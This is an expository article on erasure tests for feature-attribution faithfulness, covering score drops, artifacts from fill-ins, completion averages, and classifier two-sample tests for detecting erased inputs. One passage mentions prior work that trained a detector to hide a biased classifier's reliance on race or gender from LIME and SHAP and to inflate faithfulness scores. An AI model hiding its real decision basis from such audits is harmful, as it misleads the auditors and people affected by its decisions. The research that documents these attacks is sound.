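# Detecting erased inputs with a classifier: what it shows about drops in attribution scores

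## What is an erasure test, and why can its score drop mislead?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input a number for how much that part contributed to the output. These parts, called features, can be words or fragments of words (tokens) in a text, pixels or patches in an image, or columns in a table. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree about the same prediction, so researchers need a way to test them. A common test is to erase the features that a method ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls.

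An erasure test is meant to measure faithfulness, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. If a scan classifier bases its diagnosis on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, a faithful explanation points at the stamp, even though the stamp is medically irrelevant. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. People may find an explanation agreeable even though the model never relied on the words it highlights. The difference can matter in law. US lenders must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that if a model made the decision,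 those reasons must reflect the model's basis for it.

There is no known correct answer against which to check an estimate of which features matter to a model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who had that answer would not need the estimate. Erasing features is a way to get evidence about their importance without it.

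### Running the test

For a classifier, an erasure test goes as follows.

1. Take a natural input, meaning one drawn from the data on which people intend to use the model. Record the class that the model predicts and its score for that class, usually a probability.
2. Run the attribution method and rank the features by the numbers it gives.
3. Erase the top-ranked features by deleting, masking or replacing them. The result is an erased input, and whatever stands in for the missing features is the fill-in.
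4. Run the model on the erased input and read off its score for the *original* class, even if another class now comes out on top.
5. Subtract the new score from the old one. The difference is the score drop.

A large drop counts in the attribution's favour. The experimenter chooses how many features to erase. DeYoung and colleagues erased as many tokens as human annotators had highlighted on average in the same dataset, and also averaged the drop over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. Image researchers often call the test pixel flipping. They erase patches one after another, track the score, and summarise the curve by the area under it.

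DeYoung and colleagues gave the two text versions of the test that most later work uses. Let $f(x)$ be the model's probability for the class it predicts on the full text $x$, and keep that class fixed. Let $R$ be the set of tokens that the explanation picks out, $x \setminus R$ the text without them, and $x_R$ the text made of them alone. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R)$$

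$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing its tokens hurts the prediction, and low sufficiency, because its tokens alone nearly preserve the prediction. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) defines it as $f(x_R) - f(x)$, so higher is better. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which definition each one uses.

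Hsia and colleagues also give the example of a film review that reads "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model labels it positive with a confidence of 0.7. Erasing the tokens that the explanation highlights lowers the model's confidence in "positive" to 0.4. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The maximum possible here is 0.7, since a probability cannot fall below zero. The usual interpretation is that the erased words supplied 0.3 of the model's confidence.

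Such a number is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the usual baseline is a random ranking. On ERASER's film reviews, rankings from an attribution method named LIME did better than random rankings on both measures, scoring 0.187 against 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 against 0.330 for sufficiency (in the original sense, where lower is better). But erasing words according to the random rankings also lowered the model's confidence somewhat. Random choices may sometimes hit words that matter, or the model may do worse on any text with words missing.

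Researchers still routinely use the test. For example, *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) evaluates explanations of sentiment classifiers by masking each input's five highest-ranked features and averaging the drop in probability.

### Explanations that are themselves built by erasing

Many attribution methods also erase features to compute their scores. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counted 26 existing methods that simulate removing features. LIME and SHAP are among the best known.

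Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. To explain a prediction about a text, LIME treats each word as a switch that is on or off. It turns off random sets of words, often thousands of times, and queries the model on every altered copy $z$. Then it fits a simple linear model $g$ that predicts the score from the switches $z'$, by making

$$\sum \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

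as small as possible, where the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. Only a limited number of words may enter $g$, and their coefficients are the explanation. For images the switches control patches of similar pixels, and turning one off greys it out. Almost all the data behind a LIME explanation of a text or an image therefore consists of the model's scores on erased inputs.

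*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players, and the model's output is the payoff. Each feature's share, its Shapley value, is the average change in output when that feature joins the ones already present, taken over every order in which the features could join. The calculation needs the model's output when only some features are known, but most models cannot accept an input with gaps. Lundberg and Lee define this output as the expected output given the known features. The widely used version, Kernel SHAP, approximates it by filling the gaps with values from other records and averaging the resulting outputs, as if the features were independent. When they are not, this can produce combinations that no real record contains, such as a nine-year-old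 with a mortgage.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how often this kind of alteration produces impossible records in tabular data. He took 250 records from a census dataset, made 5,000 copies of each by adding random noise to five numerical features, and checked the copies against physical limits that ruled out negative ages, capital gains or capital losses, and more than 168 working hours in a week. About 73% of the copies broke at least one limit. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. This is probably because most people in such data have no capital gains or losses, so noise symmetric around zero makes about half of their copies negative in each of those two columns.

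Erased inputs can distort both explanations and the tests of those explanations. LIME removes words to build its ranking, and ERASER removes words to grade it. If removing certain words disrupts a model's output for reasons unrelated to their meaning, that disruption can affect both the ranking and the grade, and the agreement between them will look like faithfulness.

### What goes in the gap

Researchers have used many fill-ins. The common ones are these:

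- Deletion: DeYoung and colleagues cut the chosen tokens out and give the model the shortened text.
- A mask token, a special symbol that marks a missing word: it is one of the replacements that Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, discuss for text classifiers.
- Zero or a mean value: Hooker and colleagues set each erased pixel to the average of its colour channel.
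- Blur: the method Meaningful Perturbations smears the chosen region of an image. Covert and colleagues note that large, smooth objects such as mountains survive the smearing, so some of the information stays.
- A value from another example: Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, fill a patch with the same patch from a random training image.
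- Generated content: Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, use a generative model to paint something plausible into the hole.

Some fill-ins are much stranger than others. In its study of breast MRI scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) includes "black" and "white" fill-ins at −10 and +10 on a standardised intensity scale, which are both outside the range of the test images.

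### Two causes, one number

When the score for the film review falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the cause may be the loss of the words that carried the praise. The score may also have fallen because the remaining text is unlike any review in the model's training data. The drop of 0.3 doesn't distinguish between these causes. An unusual input can also make a model overconfident, in which case the drop understates how much the erased words contributed to the score.

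Sufficiency tests are probably more exposed to this problem than comprehensiveness tests, because they can cut a review down to so few words that it hardly resembles one. In the settings that Hase and colleagues use, a comprehensiveness test erases 5% to 50% of the tokens, while a sufficiency test keeps only 5% to 50%.

A large drop in accuracy after erasure is poor evidence that the useful information has gone. Hooker and colleagues tested an image classifier that was right on 76.68% of ordinary test images. When they replaced 90% of the pixels in each image, chosen at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Yet networks of the same design, trained from scratch on images erased in the same way, reached 63.53%, so most of what a network needs to recognise the objects was still there. The comparison does not show how much of the original drop came from the erased images being unfamiliar to the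 classifier, because the retrained networks are different models and may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored.

Hase and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a classifier learns the sentiment of single words and an erasure test replaces each word with a mask token. Every erased input is then the same mask token, which never occurred in training. The model's score for it depends largely on accidents such as the network's random initialisation, and every score drop in the test is calculated from that one arbitrary score.

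The same authors nevertheless object to calling the cause of a drop ambiguous. They argue that the cause is clear for one fixed, trained model, because someone replaced the features and the prediction changed. Asking what the model would have done if the erased input had been familiar, they say, means asking about a different model. They still think strange inputs are a problem, because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data and not its random starting point. The objection has merit, and it means that "the drop is due to strangeness" needs a more careful definition than it usually gets.

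The choice of fill-in can change which attribution method ranks first. Blücher and colleagues ranked three methods by pixel flipping, and integrated gradients came first when they filled the patches with pieces of training images but last when they used generated content. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, found the same sensitivity across images, audio and recordings of brain activity. They compared zeros, interpolation from neighbouring values, and their own fill-in, which copies values from a version of the input altered to make the model err. In all six of their settings, the method ranked most faithful with their own fill-in was different from the one ranked most faithful with either of the others. Zeros and interpolation gave different top methods in two of the six. These results don't settle which fill-in is right, and values chosen to mislead a model are hardly a neutral stand-in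 for missing information. But if score drops measured only the importance of the erased features, the top method should not change so readily with the fill-in.

### A second classifier as a check

One proposed way to measure how strange erased inputs are is to train a second classifier, called a detector, to tell them from natural inputs, then test its accuracy on examples it has not seen. If the best possible detector could do no better than a coin toss, the erased inputs would be statistically indistinguishable from natural ones, and it would be hard to explain a score drop by their strangeness. If a detector is almost always right, the drop looks suspect.

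*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes a related tool, which scores how well each altered image fits the original data so that an attribution method can give less weight to the model's output on images that fit poorly. Other researchers built detectors to cheat. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained one to recognise the altered records that those two methods feed to a model, and used it to hide a biased classifier's reliance on race or gender. Hsia and colleagues used one to inflate comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores.

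A detector learns any difference that separates the two sets of inputs, whether or not the model under test responds to it. A mask token makes an erased film review easy to detect, but that doesn't establish whether the token caused any of the 0.3 drop in score. A detector that is right nearly every time may show that the drop comes from how the features were erased rather than from the information lost with them, or it may show only that erased and natural inputs differ.

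## What makes a score drop artifactual?

A score drop is artifactual to the extent that it comes from the method of erasing features rather than from the loss of the information those features gave the model. Separating the two effects requires the scores on the natural and erased inputs, as well as the score that the kept features alone would justify.

### Splitting the drop

Let $x$ be the natural input, $x_S$ the features that the test keeps, and $\tilde{x}$ the erased input. A natural completion of $x_S$ is any natural input with the same kept features. Run the model on all of these completions, weight each by how often it occurs, and call the average score $m(x_S)$:

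$$m(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,]$$

As before, $f$ is the score for the class that the model originally predicted. The drop then splits in two:

$$f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) \;=\; \underbrace{f(x) - m(x_S)}_{\text{lost information}} \;+\; \underbrace{m(x_S) - f(\tilde{x})}_{\text{artifact}}$$

Suppose the test erases "like" and "great" from the earlier review, "I like this movie. The acting is great." Natural completions could fill the gaps with "love" and "superb", "hate" and "wooden", or thousands of other pairs. Suppose the model's average score for "positive" over all of them is 0.6 (an invented figure). The drop from 0.7 to 0.4 then splits into 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 from lost information and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from the artifact, so two thirds of it is artifactual. Either part can be negative. If the average were 0.3, lost information would account for 0.4 and the artifact for −0.1, so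 the drop would understate what the words contributed.

The equation holds for any value of $m(x_S)$, so the choice of value needs a justification. Covert and colleagues justify using the average of the classifier's output over completions. They treat the output as a probability of the label given the input, and they require outputs on partial inputs to be consistent with outputs on full inputs under the laws of probability. They prove that, for a given distribution of inputs, only this average meets the requirement. A constant fill-in also meets it, but only for an imaginary distribution in which the erased features always have that constant value.

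An ordinary input can also produce an artifact. If the fill-ins are "hate" and "awful", the result is an ordinary review that a detector would not flag, and its score for "positive" might be 0.05. The drop would then be 0.65, of which 0.55 is artifact.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make a similar distinction for experiments that disable a component of a network by overwriting its output. Overwriting deletes information, but it can also "spoof" the rest of the network, either by making the input look like a different one or by creating a combination that never arose in training. To limit spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model's predictions least. No constant carries information about the input, so any extra harm from another constant must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2-small, a small language model, using sentences that it must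 complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the least harmful constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the component's mean output. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from spoofing and didn't reflect the component's importance. These figures cover internal components on one task, so they don't measure how large the artifact is when someone erases words or pixels.

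### Rival standards

The completion average is hard to compute because almost no two long reviews share 90% of their words. Someone has to generate the completions, and errors in them affect the split. Other researchers have used different standards.

One way to identify an artifactual drop is to compare the original model with one trained on erased inputs. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fill-in is uninformative only to a model that has learned to treat it that way. On this view, the artifact is the amount by which the original model's drop exceeds the retrained model's. They illustrated the idea with synthetic data in which only four of sixteen features carried information about the label. They erased the features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. The original linear model lost accuracy quickly, while retrained models lost none until all twelve,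 or 75% of the features, were gone.

However, the original model had a use for those twelve features. All sixteen features contained a shared noise term, and a linear model fitted to such data generally puts weight on the uninformative features to cancel that noise. A retrained model can cancel it with the four that remain. Its steady accuracy shows that the label was still recoverable, but doesn't show that the original model ignored the erased features.

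Covert and colleagues prove that an optimal model trained with missing features outputs exactly the completion average, provided the missing features are chosen independently of the data. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) checked a related prediction on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of those features. The importance scores from retraining matched those from averaging the first forest's outputs over natural completions.

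Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, define the artifact as any loss of accuracy "not due to the removal of information relevant to the model". They concede that how much of a loss is artifact is generally unknown, and they estimate only an upper limit. The definition is close to what most people mean by "artifact", but it doesn't specify which information counts as relevant to a model.

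*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where that gap matters. A classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so erasing the marked pixels leaves a blank patch where the object was. A model retrained on such images can learn the answer from the position of the patch and stay accurate. By the retraining standard, the original model's entire drop is then artifact, because the retrained model loses no accuracy. By Brocki and Chung's standard, the drop looks genuine, because the original model relied on the object's pixels.

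The completion average agrees with the retrained model here, though for a different reason. If every natural image has an object on one side and the kept side is empty, every natural completion has the object under the patch.

The two standards also differ in a variation on the film review. Suppose an attribution method tends to highlight early words in positive reviews and late words in negative ones. A model retrained on the erased reviews could infer the sentiment from the position of the gaps and score this review at 1.0, although the kept words still justify only 0.6. Measured against the retrained model, the artifact is 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the "lost information" is 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3, which is negative because the gaps gave the model information. Covert and colleagues' independence condition excludes this situation, but erasure tests routinely violate the condition because the choice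 of which features to erase depends on the input. Rong and colleagues found that such leaks strongly affect results for popular attribution methods on real images. The completion average is the safer reference for an erasure test, since it depends on the kept features and not on the pattern of gaps.

### Scores that depend on the random seed

Hase and colleagues object to unfamiliar inputs because readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. The explanation can therefore legitimately depend on the training data and the training algorithm, but not on the random initial weights or the model's prior, meaning its tendencies before it has seen any data.

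A model's prior and initial weights have more influence on its output when the input is unlike anything in training, so an explanation or test score computed from such inputs doesn't mean what readers expect. Hase and colleagues call this social misalignment, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Hase and colleagues give the example of a classifier for single words that never saw a mask token in training. It shows how their objection relates to the split of a drop into lost information and an artifact. When the only word is erased, every word in the dictionary is a natural completion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the completion average is 0.5 and the model scores "superb" at 0.95. Suppose also that two copies of the classifier, trained from different random starting points, score the mask token at 0.9 and 0.2. The drop for "superb" is then 0.05 in the first copy and 0.75 in the second.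 The lost information is 0.45 in both, so the artifact is −0.4 in the first and 0.3 in the second. If the mask token happened to score exactly 0.5, the artifact would vanish, but Hase and colleagues could still object that the score came from luck and not from learning.

To test how models cope with erased text, researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, on two classification tasks, with ten random seeds each. They then erased 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared five ways to fill the gaps. The same tokens were erased for each method, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the fill-in. With BERT on film-review sentences, replacing tokens with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using the mask token.

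Averaging over completions generated by a language model was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best fill-in. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since the other fill-ins got a majority vote over ten random erasures of each text and this one got a single erasure. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure here, because good completions should make a model unsure when the kept words are uninformative. Still, the result suggests that generated completions may be a poor substitute for natural ones when completions are used as the reference.

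Hase and colleagues also trained versions of the models on data that included erased inputs. These were up to 22.9 points more accurate on erased text, and the differences between fill-ins almost disappeared. Comprehensiveness fell sharply. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best explanation found by searching random sets of tokens scored 55.78 for ordinary models and 31.62 for those trained on erased text, on a scale where 100 is a drop of 1.0. Sufficiency worsened by 16.92 points on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of tokens whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

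The evidence supports the argument only indirectly. Training on erased inputs changes the scores a great deal, but these scores are averages over ten seeds, and the argument is about how much scores differ between seeds. The two kinds of model may also rely on different words. A model trained on erased inputs may learn to spread its reliance over many words, in which case erasing a few would affect it less, and that difference would not be an artifact.

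### Explaining the function or its behaviour on natural data

A model is a function, and its outputs on strange inputs are as much a part of that function as its outputs on ordinary ones. Some researchers think explanations should describe how the function behaves on both.

A score drop can count entirely as artifact and still correctly indicate which feature the model uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give the clearest argument for this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Suppose a model takes two features, each 0 or 1, and outputs $x_1$, ignoring $x_2$. In the natural data the two features are always equal. Erasing $x_1$ from the input (1, 1) by setting it to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, which correctly reflects the model's use of $x_1$. But the only natural completion of $x_2 = 1$ is (1, 1), so the completion average is 1, no information was lost, and the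 whole drop counts as artifact.

The same conflict arises with Shapley values. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above its overall average. When they average over natural completions, the two features share the credit equally at 0.25 each, although $x_2$ does nothing. When they draw the missing values independently of the kept ones, $x_1$ gets the full 0.5 and $x_2$ gets zero. They argue that the second result is correct because a program's inputs are the causes of its output. An experimenter tests a cause by setting its value and leaving the other causes alone, even if they normally change together. Someone can likewise type numbers into a program without preserving the links that may exist between a real person's features.

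This argument doesn't justify every fill-in. Janzing and colleagues draw missing values from the natural data, so each value is realistic by itself even if the combination is not. A mask token that was absent from the model's training data, or a pixel value outside the possible range, doesn't come from the natural data. The drop it causes still shows how the function behaves, but on an input that no user will ever give it.

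Frye and colleagues reply that a model's outputs on impossible combinations of inputs are meaningless, because training constrains a model only where there is data. Two models can therefore behave almost identically in use and very differently elsewhere. They trained a neural network to predict income from census records, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Shapley values computed with unnatural combinations gave sex zero importance in the altered model, while values computed with natural completions were similar for both models.

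Another test had a known answer. Each record had twenty features that normally agreed up to some noise, and in the rare outliers the first five contradicted the rest. An outlier detector called an isolation forest classified every record correctly. Explanations based on unnatural combinations of feature values failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. Mixing values from different records had itself produced outliers. But the test defined the right answer as the features that made a record unusual in the data. Someone who wanted to know how the forest responds to arbitrary inputs could reject that definition, so the experiment doesn't refute Janzing and colleagues on their own terms.

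Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value depends on the application. One of their examples is a bank's model for predicting loan defaults. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and changing a feature that the model doesn't use is useless. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with the population average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from the Shapley values that ignore links between features. This was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model that kind of Shapley value is exactly the change in the model's output (here the log odds of default) when the feature moves to its average. The test therefore measured the same quantity as the explanation.

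In their other example, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to choose one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The ranking that accounts for links between features recovered more of the 40 true genes, because it gave credit to relevant genes that the model had left out. Such a ranking is useful to a biologist looking for genes to test, but misleading to an auditor who wants to know which genes the model uses. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that body mass index received credit for a model's mortality prediction even though the model never had it as an input.

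All the models that Chen and colleagues explain are linear, which makes describing the function look safer than it may be for other models. A linear model follows the same rule for impossible inputs as for ordinary ones. A neural network may not, so its response to a half-empty review may reveal little about how it treats complete ones. For the film review, 0.3 correctly describes what this network does when the fill-in replaces "like" and "great", but it is three times too high as an estimate of the information those two words added to the rest of the review.

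## How is a detector of erased inputs trained, and what does its accuracy measure?

Natural completions are scarce for long texts and images, but training a detector requires only natural inputs and a way to erase parts of them. Statisticians call the underlying problem two-sample testing, which means deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution.

### The classifier two-sample test

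Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the standard procedure. For erased film reviews it goes as follows.

1. Collect equal numbers of natural and erased reviews, and label the natural ones 0 and the erased ones 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label. This is the detector, and its output for a review estimates the probability that the review is an erased one.
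4. Run the detector on the test set, counting an output above 1/2 as the answer "erased". The share of correct answers is the held-out accuracy.
5. Compute a p-value, the probability of an accuracy at least this high if natural and erased reviews had the same distribution.

The last step is easy because, if the two distributions were the same, the detector would have a 1/2 chance of being right on each item. Its accuracy on $n$ test items would then be roughly normal, with mean 1/2 and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The test items must be new to the detector, since a flexible classifier can memorise its training set.

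Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried this with a neural network of only 20 hidden units. It separated conference papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning in nearly every trial. When both samples were Bayesian papers, the test wrongly detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

Friedman had already proposed a similar method in 2004, in *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing*. He trained a classifier to tell two samples apart, then compared its scores for the two samples using any standard test for one-dimensional data. As an alternative to splitting the data, he described training and scoring the classifier on all of it, then repeatedly shuffling the labels at random and retraining to learn how well the classifier does when the labels carry no information. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) traces related ideas back to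 the 1950s and 1960s.

Other statistics can be more sensitive than accuracy for this purpose. Stolte and colleagues report a criticism that tests based on accuracy can miss differences that other tests find, partly because holding out a test set leaves less data for training. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) say that accuracy also treats a highly confident answer the same as one that is nearly a guess, which makes the result noisier. Comparing the detector's average output on the two samples avoids this problem. Accuracy has the advantage of converting directly into a distance between the two distributions.

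### From accuracy to distance

Let $P$ be the distribution of natural inputs and $Q$ the distribution of erased ones. Any detector divides the possible inputs into a region $A$, which it labels natural, and the rest, which it labels erased. With balanced classes its accuracy is

$$\text{acc}(A) = \tfrac12 P(A) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - Q(A)\bigr) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\bigl(P(A) - Q(A)\bigr)$$

The best detector chooses the region where $P(A) - Q(A)$ is largest, which consists of all inputs that are likelier under $P$ than under $Q$. That largest difference is the total variation distance, TV. It is the biggest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Hence

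$$\text{acc}^{*} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{TV}$$

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and uses a detector to check whether two rounds of road tests exposed self-driving cars to comparable traffic. A trained detector corresponds to one region, which may not be the best one. Apart from sampling error, $2\,\text{acc} - 1$ is therefore at most TV, which makes it a lower bound on detectability.

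Suppose that 10% of natural reviews and 70% of reviews with deleted words contain a grammatical break. A detector that looks only for these breaks correctly classifies 90% of natural reviews and 70% of erased ones, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the distance is at least 0.60. The distance could be larger if the reviews contain other clues that this detector ignores.

The shortfall can be large. In a one-dimensional benchmark, Lu and colleagues took a reference distribution and replaced 10% of it with a narrow cluster of new values. The two versions share the other 90%, so TV is at most 0.10, and it is close to 0.10 because the cluster is narrow. The best possible accuracy is therefore nearly 0.55. Their nearest-neighbour detector reached 0.531, which implies a distance of about 0.06. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher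 and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, in which the best possible accuracy was 0.65, but a neural network with too few training examples or hidden units scored about 0.5, as if the distributions were identical.

High accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence than low accuracy. Bischoff and colleagues point out that people who evaluate generative models usually hope for low accuracy, and can get it by putting little effort into the detector. Anyone defending a fill-in as realistic has the same incentive to use a weak detector.

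Accuracy also describes two populations, whereas a score drop belongs to one input. For a single input $x$, the ideal detector's output with balanced classes is

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of $x$ among natural and erased inputs. An output of 0.9 means that $x$ is nine times as likely among erased inputs as among natural ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest inspecting these outputs to see where two distributions differ, and a pooled accuracy of 0.80 may well conceal some erased reviews at 0.99 and others at 0.5. But the output depends on a ratio. A bizarre review that is equally rare in both populations gets 0.5, so a detector does not directly measure whether an input is off-distribution.

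### Certainty and size

An accuracy only slightly above 1/2 can be overwhelming evidence that two distributions differ. Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2024), in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing*, warn against confusing the accuracy with the p-value for this reason. Two results can be equally significant and imply very different distances:

| Accuracy | Test items | Standard error at chance | Standard errors above chance | Implied distance | Lower limit of distance (95% confidence) |
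|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 0.035 | 2.83 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.51 | 20,000 | 0.0035 | 2.83 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

Both results have a p-value of about 0.002. The detector found a fairly large difference in the first case, though its size is very uncertain, and a very small but almost certainly real difference in the second. The last column applies the Wilson bound, a standard correction for sampling error that Lu and colleagues also use.

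With a small test set, by contrast, a real difference can go undetected. By a formula that Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive, a detector whose true accuracy is 0.55 has a 41% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level with 200 test items and a 99.8% chance with 2,000. Finding no significant difference on a few hundred reviews is therefore weak evidence that a fill-in is realistic.

Friedman noted that such tests "will nearly always reject given enough data", because two distributions are seldom exactly equal. We can be nearly certain before collecting any data that reviews with words erased have a different distribution from complete ones. The p-value therefore mostly reflects the number of test items, and the implied distance with its confidence limit is more useful.

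*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) replaces the hypothesis of no difference with the hypothesis that the difference is below a chosen tolerance. It tests a classifier's predicted probabilities this way by training a detector to tell real labels from labels drawn at random according to those probabilities. The same approach would suit erased inputs. Rejecting the hypothesis establishes that the difference exceeds the tolerance, but failing to reject it may just mean that the detector was weak.

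### Why accuracy rises with the number of dimensions

Many differences that are individually too small to notice can together make two distributions easy to separate. Bischoff and colleagues illustrate this by shifting the mean of every dimension by a quarter of a standard deviation. For $d$ independent, normally distributed features, the best possible accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.25\sqrt{d}}{2}\right)$$

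where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. That gives 0.55 for one feature, 0.65 for ten, 0.89 for a hundred and more than 0.999 for a thousand. Each feature supplies a faint clue. When the detector adds the clues up, the signal grows in proportion to $d$ and the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

Real features are correlated, so their clues partly overlap and the rise is usually slower. Still, extra features can never reduce the distance, because the ideal detector could ignore them. A fill-in that is slightly wrong in each of the 3,072 colour values of a small 32 by 32 pixel photograph may be almost perfectly detectable, even if no single pixel looks odd.

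When a detector's accuracy is close to 1.0, it is no longer useful for comparing fill-ins. Bischoff and colleagues fitted two simple generative models to images of the handwritten digit 1. One produced visibly better digits than the other, yet a detector distinguished either model's output from real digits with an accuracy of 1.0.

### Choices that change the result

An erased review shares most of its words with its original, so both versions belong in the same split. If the original is in the training set and the erased version is in the test set, a detector that has memorised the original as natural will tend to classify the erased version as natural too, which can push accuracy below 1/2. Accuracy can also be too high if the natural and erased examples come from different reviews and erased copies of the same review appear in both splits, because recognising the review then reveals its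 label. The safest design is to erase the same reviews that serve as natural examples and keep all versions of each review in one split. Because these versions are not independent, the standard error formula $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ is no longer exact, and resampling whole groups of versions gives a more reliable estimate.

Raw accuracy is misleading when the classes differ in size. With five erased copies for every natural review, a detector that labels every input "erased" is right 83% of the time. Grosso and colleagues therefore average the accuracies on the two classes. The proof above uses this balanced accuracy, which can therefore be converted into a distance whatever the sample sizes. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, average the two classes' error rates in the same way, but find that severe imbalance also makes the test less sensitive, because the larger class dominates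 training. They divide the larger sample into blocks about the size of the smaller one, train a classifier for each block and combine the resulting p-values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) instead uses the AUC, which here is the probability that a random erased input gets a higher score than a random natural one. Chance performance gives an AUC of 1/2 whatever the class proportions, but $2\,\text{AUC} - 1$ does not generally equal the total variation distance.

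F1 scores are harder to interpret. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that really are erased) and recall (the share of erased inputs that the detector flags). In a balanced test set, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.5, although it has learned nothing. A detector that has learned something can also have a low F1. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) reports a test in which a detector of edited photographs had an F1 of 0.203. It flagged only 11% of the edited images, but 96% of its flags were right. Its accuracy was 0.554, which implies a small distance of about 0.11, while the detector that flags everything establishes no distance despite its higher F1.

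The type of detector affects which differences it finds. Friedman expected nearest-neighbour methods to do well when two samples differ in many variables, and decision trees when they differ in a few. For tabular records, Slack and colleagues used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Since any detector gives only a lower bound, it makes sense to try several and keep the best, as long as the choice is made on data separate from the final test set. Lu and colleagues retrain the detector several times and report how much the result varies, because a different random start can change the accuracy. More training data usually improves the detector but leaves fewer items for the test, a trade-off that Lopez-Paz and Oquab discuss.

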